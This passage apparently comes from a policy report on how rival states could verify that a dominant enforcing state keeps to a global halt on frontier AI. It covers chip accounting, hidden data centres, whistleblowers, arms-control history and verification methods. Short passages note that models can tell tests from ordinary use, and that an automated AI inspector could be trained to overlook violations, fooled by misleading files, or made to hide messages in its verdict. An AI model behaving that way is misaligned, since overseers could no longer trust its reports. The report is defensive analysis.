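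Small errors matter because the limits in MIRI's draft are so low. An H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second in training if it runs at roughly 40% of its maximum. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 87.6 million chip-hours a year. If inspectors could account for its work only to within 5%, the missing chip-hours would allow about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six times the draft's limit for one training run. Baker and colleagues accept that outside measurements suit agreements in which a small share of undeclared computing is not a major concern.

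The enforcer could avoid much of this difficulty by turning chips off. An inspector can confirm that a data centre has no power without knowing anything about AI. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the fallback when other methods leave doubt. The enforcer could not turn off the chips that run its enforcement AI, so it would still need a way to show what those chips were doing.

Another option is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Chips training a model together must exchange large amounts of data, whereas a finished model can answer questions with much less. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. They think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not need to see any code. The limit would not stop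 small experiments within a single group.

### Searching for undeclared data centres

The chip count would probably be incomplete, so a rival would also search for hidden data centres by looking for buildings, heat and electricity use. The rival can use satellites without the enforcer's permission, but it would need access to the enforcer's airspace to fly aircraft and the cooperation of the enforcer's power companies to get electricity records.

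Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how much harder the search becomes as sites get smaller. The last column of the table is based on the same H100 speed assumed above.

| Size of site in H100s, or equivalent chips | What it looks like if nobody disguises it | Time needed for 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large power user with cooling equipment to match | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | A small building with cooling towers or large chillers, using about 10 megawatts | 3 days |
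| 1,000 | A building with chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 1 month |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months |

Satellites can reliably detect data centres with about 10,000 chips or more, but that figure rests on a single public analysis. Its automated classifier detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in the test but missed all of the few smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten say intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. However, there are many buildings to rule out. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

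Whether satellites are good enough depends on how much compute a dangerous system needs. A site too small for them to find reliably could exceed MIRI's limit in a month. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban only training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. A site with 10,000 chips would need about eight years for a run of that size, so it would be of little use to a secret programme if a dangerous system needed that much compute.

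A state that deliberately hid a site would be harder to catch. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that even a site equivalent to 100,000 H100s is technically feasible under water, but only under demanding conditions. No single detection method would be enough, but several used together would make the site considerably harder to hide. According to the study, an underground site would be easier to maintain and to build unnoticed than an underwater one, though perhaps easier to detect once finished.

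Baker and colleagues regard satellite images and visits to suspicious sites as supplementary evidence because a determined state could get around them. But hiding a building from satellites takes extra money and specialist contractors, so more people know about it. Even if the satellites find nothing, one of those people may later reveal the programme.

### Finding out whether research has stopped

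A secret programme could make progress without running any large training jobs. Its researchers might spend several years improving algorithms and leave the training until the end. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that around half had been developed with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

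Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret programme would eventually need more chips to overtake the frontier. Scher suggests reviewing all training on monitored chips for methods that nobody had published or declared before the halt. This review could expose secret research if the enforcer used the results in a declared data centre, but not if it also did the training in secret.

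Inspectors could watch the organisations most able to do forbidden work. Scher lists 28 possible measures, including full-time auditors inside AI companies, records of experiments, and AI systems that check code and report only possible violations. Permanent auditors have a precedent in the United States, which has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Automated code review would need more development, because inspectors would have to know that it covered all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

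Inspectors could also test the enforcer's declared models at regular intervals. If a model had become more capable and no permitted change explained it, they would have reason to investigate. The tests would not cover models that the enforcer kept secret, and some models can now distinguish tests from ordinary use.

#### Tracking researchers

People are easier to count than experiments. Scher estimates that thousands to tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to frontier AI development. Inspectors could ask each of them to report changes of employer and look for groups who disappeared from public work at the same time. Financial records might show who was hiring them or renting chips. One move to a military laboratory proves nothing by itself, but 50 in one year would give inspectors a reason to ask questions.

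This kind of monitoring intrudes on the lives of people who may have done nothing wrong, and a government could misuse it against political opponents. It would also miss researchers the enforcer had trained in secret. It works best early in a halt, while most people who know how to build frontier systems are well known in their field.

#### Interviews and whistleblowers

Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in papers about prominent models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3, and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many people who would notice a violation, such as builders and maintenance staff. A secret programme of similar size would have to keep hundreds of people quiet.

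Suppose each member of a programme has a 0.5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one member will report it is 78% in a programme of 300 people and 14% in a programme of 30. An enforcer could therefore reduce the risk of exposure by keeping the group small and choosing loyal people, and AI systems that do research would make a small group more productive. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain involved even then, because someone has to build the data centres and direct the work.

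Interviews and whistleblower schemes need no new technology. Staff would have regular private meetings with inspectors, so that asking for one would not attract attention. Staff could also see parts of their employer's declaration in confidence and say whether they were true. Scher recommends rewarding informants, citing the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests asylum for informants and their families.

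Nobody knows how well this would work against a government determined to keep a secret. Its staff might be afraid to talk or believe the programme was protecting their country. Lie detectors would not resolve this doubt, since scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. Scher still considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the best available ways to find a covert project. He also thinks secret data centres are the hardest problem for verification, and that they would become a more serious problem if AI systems learned to do most of the research.

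### What changes when the enforcer is the state under inspection

Most proposals for verification assume that powerful states check each other or that an international body checks everyone. An enforcer has more ways to hide a programme than the states it polices, and more influence over the people who would look for one.

The enforcing state may own a large share of the world's chips, which makes the same percentage error more dangerous. If inspectors cannot account for 1% of the chips, a stock of 100,000 leaves 1,000 unaccounted for, while a stock of 10 million leaves 100,000, enough for a major training site. A rival should therefore insist on a more exact count from the enforcer than the enforcer needs from anyone else, or ask it to destroy part of its stock.

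The enforcer may also run the intelligence services that other countries rely on. Baker and colleagues suggest that a country with weak intelligence services could trust the United States and China to watch each other, because each would want to expose the other. That works if there are two strong powers, but if one state dominates the halt, its allies would be relying on the suspected state for information about itself. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence services, and an AI agency would probably depend on them too.

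A large rival such as China would have its own sources of evidence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that American AI companies have weak security and that open societies are easier to spy on, which would make an American enforcer easier to watch than a Chinese one. But an enforcer that wanted to hide a programme would not run it at a company with weak security. The article also reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with its R1 model in January 2025, even though the United States had been following Chinese AI closely for years.

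Some safeguards for inspected states would work badly if the enforcer were the state being inspected. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee interviews to prevent misconduct by inspectors, but the enforcer's officials would then be present while its staff decided whether to report it. An informant would also need asylum in a country that could resist the enforcer's pressure. Inspectors should come mainly from other countries, and officials from a neutral state could observe the interviews instead of the enforcer's own.

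Rivals may have to trust the enforcer's equipment as well. If the enforcer is the United States, American companies will have designed most of its AI chips, and a Chinese inspector would have little reason to trust security features those companies had built. Separate sensors from a supplier both sides trust would be more convincing, though less precise.

A right to inspect sites might go unused. Scher points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a member demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, with no right of refusal. No state has ever used this power. A small country might hesitate to demand a search of the state that enforces the halt, particularly if it depended on that state for its security. An international body could order inspections at random, so that no country had to accuse the enforcing state.

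Koopmanschap and Barten say they did not study how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, so the research is weakest on the question that matters most to the enforcer's rivals.

### Why better algorithms make small programmes more dangerous

As algorithms improve, a secret programme that needs 10,000 chips today may need far fewer in a few years. Estimates of how fast this happens differ widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses results from many tests to estimate that the compute needed for a given capability has been falling about sixfold a year. For models with the best algorithms of their time, it puts the rate at about ninefold a year, with a range from threefold to 40-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a rate of roughly twofold to sixfold a year, based on a 2024 study. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports published estimates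 from threefold to 60-fold a year.

A reasonable central estimate is about sixfold a year, but the true rate could easily be half or double that. The table applies several of these rates to a programme that now needs 10,000 chips.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Chips needed after one year | Chips needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5,000 | 1,250 |
| 3 times | 3,333 | 370 |
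| 6 times | 1,667 | 46 |
| 9 times | 1,111 | 14 |
| 40 times | 250 | Fewer than 1 |

At the central rate, a programme that satellites could probably find now would fit into a small room in three years. This assumes that the trend will continue and that it applies equally to small programmes, both of which are doubtful. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. A small secret programme would gain less from these changes than a large public one.

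A halt would also slow the trend by banning much of the research behind it. Scher guesses that work on frontier AI would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress fell in proportion, a crude assumption, the improvement that now takes one year would take at least ten. But an enforcer with a secret programme could keep its discoveries to itself. Its rivals would then overestimate how many chips it needed and look for sites that were too large.

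*The Closing Window* warns that controlling compute would probably become infeasible if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip. Baker and colleagues also doubt that inspections could prevent violations indefinitely, and see verification partly as a way to gain time to prepare defences. In a halt that might last decades, evidence about people and research therefore becomes more important over time.

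### How far a clean inspection should reassure a rival

Each inspection that finds nothing should make a rival somewhat less suspicious. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the amount. Let *p* be the probability that the rival first gives to a secret programme, and *d* the chance that one inspection would detect it. After *n* clean inspections, the probability is

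*p*(1 − *d*)ⁿ / [*p*(1 − *d*)ⁿ + 1 − *p*].

Suppose the rival initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a secret programme exists, and each inspection has a 20% chance of finding a programme if there is one. The chance that five inspections would all miss it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If all five find nothing, the formula gives a new estimate of 0.098 / (0.098 + 0.7), or about 12%. A more suspicious rival that started at 60% would still be at about 33% after the same five inspections.

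The formula assumes that every inspection has an independent chance of finding the programme, wherever it is. If half of possible programmes would be in places inspectors never go, inspections can only reduce the rival's suspicion of the other half.

| Clean inspections | Inspectors can reach every possible programme | Half of possible programmes are out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
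| 1 | 26% | 28% |
| 5 | 12% | 22% |
| 10 | 4% | 19% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 18% |

In the right-hand column, the figure never falls below about 18% (0.15 / (0.15 + 0.7) = 0.176), however many times inspectors visit the same places. The rival would learn more from access to one new type of site, or from a good whistleblower scheme, which can cover places that inspectors do not know about.

In one example in the last section, a rival had reason to start hidden work once the risk that the enforcing state had a secret programme exceeded 2%. Inspectors who could reach every possible programme would need 14 clean inspections to bring the risk below that level. If more than about 5% of possible programmes were out of reach, no number of clean inspections would be enough.

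Past inspections also become less reassuring over time, because an enforcer that is honest this year may cheat next year. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that it starts a secret programme, and inspectors visit once a year with the same 20% chance of finding a programme if there is one. If they kept finding nothing, the rival's estimate of the chance that a programme exists would settle at about 10% before each visit and 8% after it. Inspections would have to continue for as long as the halt did just to keep the estimate at that level.

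An inspection can also produce a false alarm. AI Frontiers describes how the United States might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when it was preparing a national cloud computing service. An enforcer's legitimate surveillance systems could cause the same mistake. Suppose inspections of an honest enforcer raised an alarm 10% of the time. A rival that initially saw a 30% chance of a secret programme should raise its estimate only to 46% after one alarm. The enforcer would still be slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty, so the rival should ask for a further inspection before it retaliates.

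### South Africa's nuclear disarmament

South Africa is the best-known case of a state that gave up a secret weapons programme and then had to convince inspectors that nothing was left. It built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1989 and made parts for a seventh. In February 1990 its president, F. W. de Klerk, ordered them destroyed. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and signed an inspection agreement with the IAEA that September, without revealing that it had ever had the weapons.

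The IAEA began inspections in South Africa in November 1991. To check that the country's list of nuclear sites and materials was complete, it had to work out how much weapons-grade uranium the country could have made. According to the website Nuclear Weapon Archive, inspectors found about 400 kilograms of it and immediately suspected that some had come from weapons. The IAEA reported in September 1992 that it had found no evidence of missing sites or materials, but that the uranium figures for two enrichment plants did not add up.

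On 24 March 1993, de Klerk told parliament about the former weapons programme. The IAEA then sent weapons experts to examine how South Africa had dismantled it. As IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes, the inspectors:

- compared the uranium that had entered the pilot enrichment plant with its recorded products and waste;
- read many thousands of operating records to estimate how much the plant could have made;
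- traced weapons-grade uranium from the plant to the weapons builders and back;
- interviewed the main people in the programme;
- compared numbers on surviving weapon parts with the builders' logbooks;
- watched workers fill two underground test shafts with sand and concrete.

South Africa let IAEA inspectors visit every site they asked to see, including some it had not listed as part of the programme. By September 1993 the IAEA had carried out 22 missions and more than 150 inspections. It found the evidence consistent with South Africa's account, and the amount of weapons-grade uranium consistent with what the pilot plant could have produced. This took 22 months, even though the programme had only six weapons and South Africa was cooperating. Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, three officials from the IAEA's safeguards department, later wrote that the work had required large resources and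 access to disused plants and their archives.

Some questions remained open. South Africa had kept no records of the ordinary uranium it supplied to the weapons programme, or of how it took apart its first device. It also destroyed most of the secret documents in the week before de Klerk's speech. South African History Online puts the number destroyed at about 12,000 and says their loss has left significant gaps in the historical record. The figures for the second enrichment plant, which made uranium for power stations, still did not add up in September 1993. *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Heinonen, 2014) notes that work on this plant's output continued after the IAEA reached its conclusions about the weapons.

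The IAEA dealt with the remaining doubt partly through continued access. South Africa gave the agency a standing invitation to visit any place connected with the former programme, and the agency planned to ask for access to other places case by case. An enforcer could make the same offer, and an invitation to inspect any site at any time would be much more persuasive than a list of sites the enforcer had chosen.

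The South African case is only moderately encouraging for a halt. South Africa wanted to rejoin the international community and had no role in enforcing the treaty against others. Its inspectors could also compare the amounts of uranium entering and leaving a plant years later, because uranium that goes in has to come out in some form. Computing leaves no similar physical trace, so if nobody measured what a chip did last year, an inspector may have no way to find out now. An enforcer that wants to be believed later would have to start keeping tamper-proof records of its chips and experiments before the halt begins, and preserve them, unlike South Africa, which destroyed its documents.

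## What inspectors would learn besides compliance

South Africa had already dismantled its weapons when it invited inspectors to visit any place connected with them, but an enforcer would still be using many of the sites a rival most wanted to see. A data centre that might hide a secret programme might also run the systems used to find and disable forbidden projects abroad, and inspectors could hardly check for the programme without learning about those systems. Access that proves compliance also reveals secrets an adversary could exploit, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off.

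### Enough monitoring, but not too much

Military spending was about 2.2% of the world's economic output in 2016, and rival states could often save money by agreeing to arm less. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of cheating, the usual explanation, does not fully account for why they seldom do, because a state that meant to comply could let the other side inspect it. Something must also make honest states unwilling to allow inspections.

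In their model, one state might arm and another might monitor it. Each round has four steps:

1. The monitoring state offers terms or takes costly action, such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own.
2. The other state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the terms.
3. If it accepts, it can still try to arm in secret. An attempt costs *k* and has a chance λ of succeeding in that round.
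4. If the attempt does not succeed at once, the monitoring state has a chance τ of detecting it. Inspections raise τ.

A deal has to meet two requirements. The first, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement, is that cheating must not pay. Let *R* be how much better off the inspected state is under the deal than after getting caught, and *G* how much better off it would be with the new weapons than after getting caught. Leaving out the discounting of later payoffs, it has no reason to cheat when

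[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *R* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

The right side is what the state expects to gain from an attempt, and the left side is what it expects to lose, since the deal ends if the attempt succeeds and becomes obvious, or if it fails and the other party notices. With *R* = 20, *G* = 100, *k* = 2 and λ = 0.1, inspectors need at least a 33% chance of detection. If the state could arm twice as fast, so that λ = 0.2, they would need 88%.

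The second, the security requirement, is that inspections must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If the deal is worth 30 to the monitoring state, and an attack is worth 10 without inspections plus 4 for every 10 percentage points of detection, the state would prefer to attack once detection exceeds 50%. These illustrative figures show how the two requirements can conflict.

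| Chance of detection | Enough to deter slow arming (λ = 0.1)? | Enough to deter fast arming (λ = 0.2)? | Safe for the inspected state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | No | Yes |
| 40% | Yes | No | Yes |
| 60% | Yes | No | No |
| 90% | Yes | Yes | No |

Both states can accept inspections that catch 40% of attempts if arming is slow, but no level of inspection satisfies both if it is fast. This is another reason to lengthen the enforcer's breakout time in a halt, since its rivals would then need to see less.

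Coe and Vaynman also find that without the trade-off, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. Inspectors could then watch everything at no risk to the inspected state, and the monitoring state would be no worse off than without a deal. This result is less reassuring for a rival that has weakened itself by joining a halt.

### Warships, aircraft and missiles

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three arms races: Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers in the Cold War. Together these account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but nobody knows how much of that spending better inspections could have prevented.

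Between the wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them and the naval treaties needed no inspections. Limits on aircraft would have needed inspectors, because a factory that made airliners could quickly switch to bombers. Inspections were feasible, as the Allies had already supervised German disarmament closely enough to satisfy both Britain and France. But Britain refused inspections at home because its stocks of war material had become dangerously low. It had promised to defend France against Germany, and it feared the French would stop believing the promise if they saw those stocks. A state enforcing an AI halt might have a similar weakness to hide. If its system for detecting violations had large gaps, an inspection that confirmed its own compliance could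 also show other states how to avoid detection.

In the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons they could count for themselves. Coe and Vaynman compare a proposed freeze on missiles and bombers, which failed in 1964, with the SALT I agreements of 1972. American officials publicly asked for inspections under the freeze but privately did not want Soviet inspectors in their own factories. Satellites later made inspections unnecessary. They could see launchers better than missiles, so SALT I limited launchers. The comparison is imperfect because the freeze would also have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers.

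The INF Treaty of 1987 needed inspections because the missiles it banned travelled on mobile launchers. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, but American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in the United States. The final treaty allowed short-notice visits to listed sites and permanent monitoring at the gates of one missile factory on each side. The Soviet factory made both a banned missile and a similar-looking permitted one, so the Americans designed a scanner that measured enough of each missile to tell the two apart without opening their containers.

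The Soviet position had changed too. Political leaders decided that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide disorder in the armed forces, and overruled them. How severe the trade-off is therefore depends partly on who judges it. An enforcer's intelligence agencies might likewise exaggerate the danger of access to avoid embarrassment.

### The inspections in Iraq

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. It set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check, and made lifting sanctions depend on the result. Iraq hid parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological programme for years, until the defection of President Saddam Hussein's son-in-law exposed them. By 1996 Iraq had suspended the programmes, although investigators concluded after the 2003 invasion that it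 had planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

Coe and Vaynman explain why Iraq kept obstructing inspectors when it had no weapons to hide. The Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes, also protected Saddam. Inspectors wanted to interview its staff and search presidential palaces big enough to hold a laboratory, but Saddam lived in those palaces and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Accounts cited by Coe and Vaynman say that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had penetrated inspection teams and used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Captured recordings show Saddam's officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Most of the obstructed visits were to sites connected with Saddam's security.

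#### Two eavesdropping operations

In January 1999, newspapers reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM to listen to Iraq's security services. The US government confirmed part of the story, saying that it had installed equipment at UNSCOM's request to intercept coded radio messages (Arms Control Today, *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*). Officials gave UNSCOM what was relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. The newspapers reported that this material had helped the United States choose targets for its December 1998 air strikes on Iraq. American officials blamed Iraq for using the same organisations to guard its weapons and its leader. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that they also denied working with UNSCOM to overthrow Saddam.

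In March, Gellman (1999) described in The Washington Post a second operation, which was carried out without UNSCOM's knowledge. UNSCOM had video cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites, and in 1996 it began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio. According to Gellman's sources, the American technicians who built the relay stations were intelligence operatives and had hidden antennas in the stations to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. Those messages had little to do with forbidden weapons. American officials told Gellman that they had considered the risk of discrediting international arms control, but thought the stakes were high and discovery was unlikely.

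The evidence for the second operation is weaker because it comes from unnamed officials and classified documents. The government would neither confirm nor deny it. Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, doubted the story because Iraqi technicians often took the stations apart and should have found anything that did not belong. His successor, Richard Butler, reportedly said in private that if it was true, the two of them had been "played for suckers". Ekeus was more critical by 2002. He told Swedish Radio that the United States had sought information on how Iraq's security services were organised and where Saddam was, according to BBC News' *Iraq arms teams were 'manipulated'* (2002).

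#### What the reports did to trust

Iraq had banned inspections in August 1998 and stopped all monitoring that October, before the reports appeared, but the reports made it much harder to bring UNSCOM back. For years Iraq had called the inspectors spies, and Inter Press Service judged that the reports appeared to prove it right and had badly damaged the American position at the UN. A UN panel recommended that future inspectors be UN employees wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, Ekeus and Butler all feared the allegations would hamper the verification of later agreements. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body, but in a September 2002 letter to the UN, Iraq still cited Ekeus's interview as proof of espionage.

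Meanwhile, senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, although some of their analysts had suggested that Saddam might be protecting himself. Coe and Vaynman believe that without the trade-off Iraq would have opened up to inspectors and avoided the 2003 war. The claim that Iraq would have opened up is well supported, but it is less certain that this would have prevented the war, because the United States also wanted to remove Saddam and might not have stopped trying once inspectors were satisfied.

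### What the enforcer would expose

Under a halt, the inspected state would be powerful, so it would have less reason than Iraq to fear invasion. But it could still lose its lead or its ability to catch violators.

The computer scientist Mark Daley applied Coe and Vaynman's theory to AI in *Proving the Negative*, published in the online magazine War on the Rocks in August 2026. He imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare large training runs in advance and let monitors check them. Monitors might ask how many chips a data centre has, how it connects them, how busy they are and what they are training. From the answers, they could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which buildings do national security work.

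Daley's agreement would let frontier development continue. An enforcer would have the additional secrets of a police force.

| What inspectors might see | Why they would look | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Locations of sensors | To check that they are not part of a secret programme | Hide work where no sensor reaches |
| Detection methods | To confirm what the enforcement AI is for | Design a site that stays below the alarm threshold |
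| Cyber tools | To check that the team building them is not doing frontier research | Repair the weaknesses the tools rely on |
| Model weights | To compare the models in use with those declared | Copy the models and run them |
| Military sites | To search for hidden chips | Choose targets for an attack |

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) describes a case of this kind from 1979, when Americans feared that the Soviet Union had obtained secret details of US reconnaissance satellites and would learn to deceive them. Members of Congress then questioned whether the United States could still verify the next missile agreement, SALT II.

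A leak from the enforcer could do more damage than Coe and Vaynman's model allows for. In the model, leaked secrets help only the state that sent the inspectors. But a leaked detection method could spread to every government or company that wanted to break the halt, so even a rival that sincerely supported the halt might agree that the enforcer should keep some secrets.

### Why honest secrecy looks like cheating

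An enforcer might close a building to inspectors to protect its detection system, but it would also close the building to hide a secret programme. If a cheating enforcer would always refuse access and an honest one would refuse 80% of the time, a rival that initially sees a 30% chance of cheating should, by Bayes' rule, raise its estimate only to 35% after a refusal. In a similar case, American officials read too much into Iraqi refusals that an innocent government would also have had reason to make.

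An enforcer that refuses inspection cannot show that it has stopped, even if its refusal is only weak evidence of cheating. If inspections were safe enough that an honest enforcer would refuse only 10% of the time, a refusal should raise a rival's estimate of the chance that the enforcer is cheating to 81%. Safer inspections would therefore help a rival even when the enforcer refused them, because the enforcer would have fewer innocent reasons to refuse.

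Daley expects fear of espionage and doubt about compliance to reinforce each other. A state that fears espionage restricts access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof, which requires more intrusive inspections and so increases the fear of espionage. Better AI makes both problems worse, since a system that can spot a forbidden training run in a stream of data can also infer other things from that data. The inspected state also has to worry about what future systems might extract from data it hands over today.

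Technical evidence alone will not settle how much access is enough. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and, as Daley points out, neither came from seismology. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

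The enforcer could ease the trade-off before inspectors arrived. Coe and Vaynman find that it is worst when a state keeps what inspectors must see next to other secrets. An enforcer could put its detection systems in a few small buildings, far from its large stocks of chips, and open everything else to inspectors. The hard part would be finding a way for inspectors to check those few buildings.

### Checking without seeing everything

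Vaynman argues that a safe inspection needs what she calls demonstrable control. Both sides must be able to limit what the inspection collects, and the inspected state must be able to confirm that the limit was kept. A camera fixed to a wall has a known field of view, but a human inspector can look around, and nobody can prove what the inspector remembers. Daley asks for a similar property, which he calls filterability, but says it is still conjecture that monitors of frontier computing could achieve it against a hostile state.

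#### Managed access

In this arrangement, inspectors enter a site, but the two sides agree on where they can go, what instruments they can carry and what the enforcer may cover up. The inspectors then report what they find. The rival has to trust that the enforcer is not covering up a violation, and the enforcer has to trust that inspectors will not deduce too much from what they see.

States have used this method for decades. The inspection posts at missile factory gates under the INF Treaty were one form of it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host state cover equipment and switch off computers during a challenge inspection. An inspection under those rules would be of little use for checking what the computers were doing.

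Managed access would suit AI best where inspectors can determine from outside how much computing a site could do. A data centre uses roughly one kilowatt for each H100. If inspectors metered every cable entering the enforcer's closed room and found that it drew 100 kilowatts, the room could run only about 100 chips, which would need around ten months to do 10²⁴ FLOP. The rival would learn nothing about the detection systems inside except that they were too small to hide a large training run. Inspectors would still have to rule out a hidden cable or generator, and the meter would not reveal small experiments.

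#### Neutral inspectors

A third party could see everything and tell the rival only whether the enforcer was complying. Coe and Vaynman think this would remove the trade-off in principle. But the rival would have to trust the inspectors not to overlook a violation, and the enforcer would have to trust them not to pass on what they see or let spies join them.

Neutral inspectors also exist already, but UNSCOM, which inspected Iraq, had no intelligence service of its own and borrowed people and equipment from governments. Gellman reports that the CIA told the American deputy to UNSCOM's chairmen about the hidden antennas, but not the chairmen themselves. An inspectorate for AI would have a similar weakness, since many of the people who could recognise forbidden research have worked for companies in the United States or China. It could train its own staff and buy its own instruments, though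 that would take years.

#### Information barriers

An information barrier is a device that takes a detailed measurement and releases only an agreed part of it, often just a yes or no. An early example, the scanner at the Soviet missile factory, let inspectors tell a banned missile from a permitted one without revealing the permitted missile's design. Engineers have since worked on barriers that would confirm an object is a nuclear warhead while hiding how it works.

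For a halt, a sealed box in a data centre could record power use and network traffic and report only whether they matched the enforcer's declaration. The rival would have to trust that the box couldn't be made to give false reports, and the enforcer would have to trust that it had no hidden transmitter. Both could examine the design and take apart randomly chosen boxes. Even this might not be enough. If Gellman's sources are right, Iraqi technicians repeatedly dismantled the relay stations without finding the antennas. Coe and Vaynman note that the Soviet Union, after accepting the missile scanner, complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

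Simple, familiar equipment helps because both sides know what it can do. A state that wanted to use its most advanced sensor would have to explain how it worked, which might reveal one of the state's own secrets. Daley warns that a long series of even limited reports could show the rhythm of a laboratory's work, and weekly yes-or-no answers from 200 sites would total 10,400 a year. Barriers for missiles have worked in practice, but those for large data centres are still proposals.

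#### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a person could prove to a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours without saying which is which. The friend hides the balls, chooses whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. Someone bluffing would be right half the time, so their chance of giving 20 correct answers in a row would be less than one in a million.

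An enforcer could use cryptography to lock its computing records against later changes, and then prove that none of the recorded jobs broke the limit. Inspectors would see only the proof, so the enforcer would not have to trust them with its code or model weights. Both sides would have to trust the mathematics and the software, which their own experts could check.

However, the proof covers only the records. It cannot show that the enforcer recorded every job or declared every chip, so the rival still has to trust whatever produced the records, such as a security feature in the chip or a sensor on the cable. Cryptographers have worked out the mathematics, but nobody has shown that a complete system would work at the scale of a frontier data centre. Daley cites an experiment that measured and reduced leaks in six small verification tasks, and says this is far from protecting a whole inspection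 system against a hostile state. He recommends that both sides start testing together before they negotiate. Scientists tested methods for the nuclear test ban treaty in this way for two decades, but two decades would be much too slow for AI.

#### Automated inspectors

An AI system could read the enforcer's code, experiment records and model weights and report only whether the enforcer has complied. It could interpret far more than a simple sensor can. The two sides could run it on an isolated computer and destroy its memory after it reports, whereas a human inspector would remember what they saw.

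An automated inspector requires more trust than any of the other methods. The rival has to be sure that the enforcer has not trained the inspector to ignore certain violations or tricked it with misleading files, and the enforcer has to be sure that nobody has hidden a message in the verdict. Neither can settle this by reading the inspector's code, because much of an AI system's behavior depends on weights that people cannot easily interpret. Vaynman expected AI to make inspections less acceptable, both for this reason and because of the secrecy around the most advanced algorithms. A halt would help in one respect, since both sides could choose an older model and spend years studying it. For now, an automated inspector that two hostile governments would both accept is only a proposal.

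A bare verdict would also be hard to act on. If the system reported a violation, the enforcer could say the system was wrong, and the rival would have no evidence to show anyone else. The two sides would need to agree in advance on what would happen next, such as a visit by neutral inspectors within days. Daley notes that speed is essential, because detecting a forbidden model only after someone has trained and copied it is too late for a warning.

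## Telling enforcement AI apart from forbidden AI

An inspector with full access to one of the enforcer's closed buildings would still have to decide whether the halt permitted the AI work inside. Enforcement AI may search for hidden data centres, read intercepted messages or break into a violator's computers, and this work requires much the same equipment, people and software as frontier training and research.

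### How permitted work can hide a secret programme

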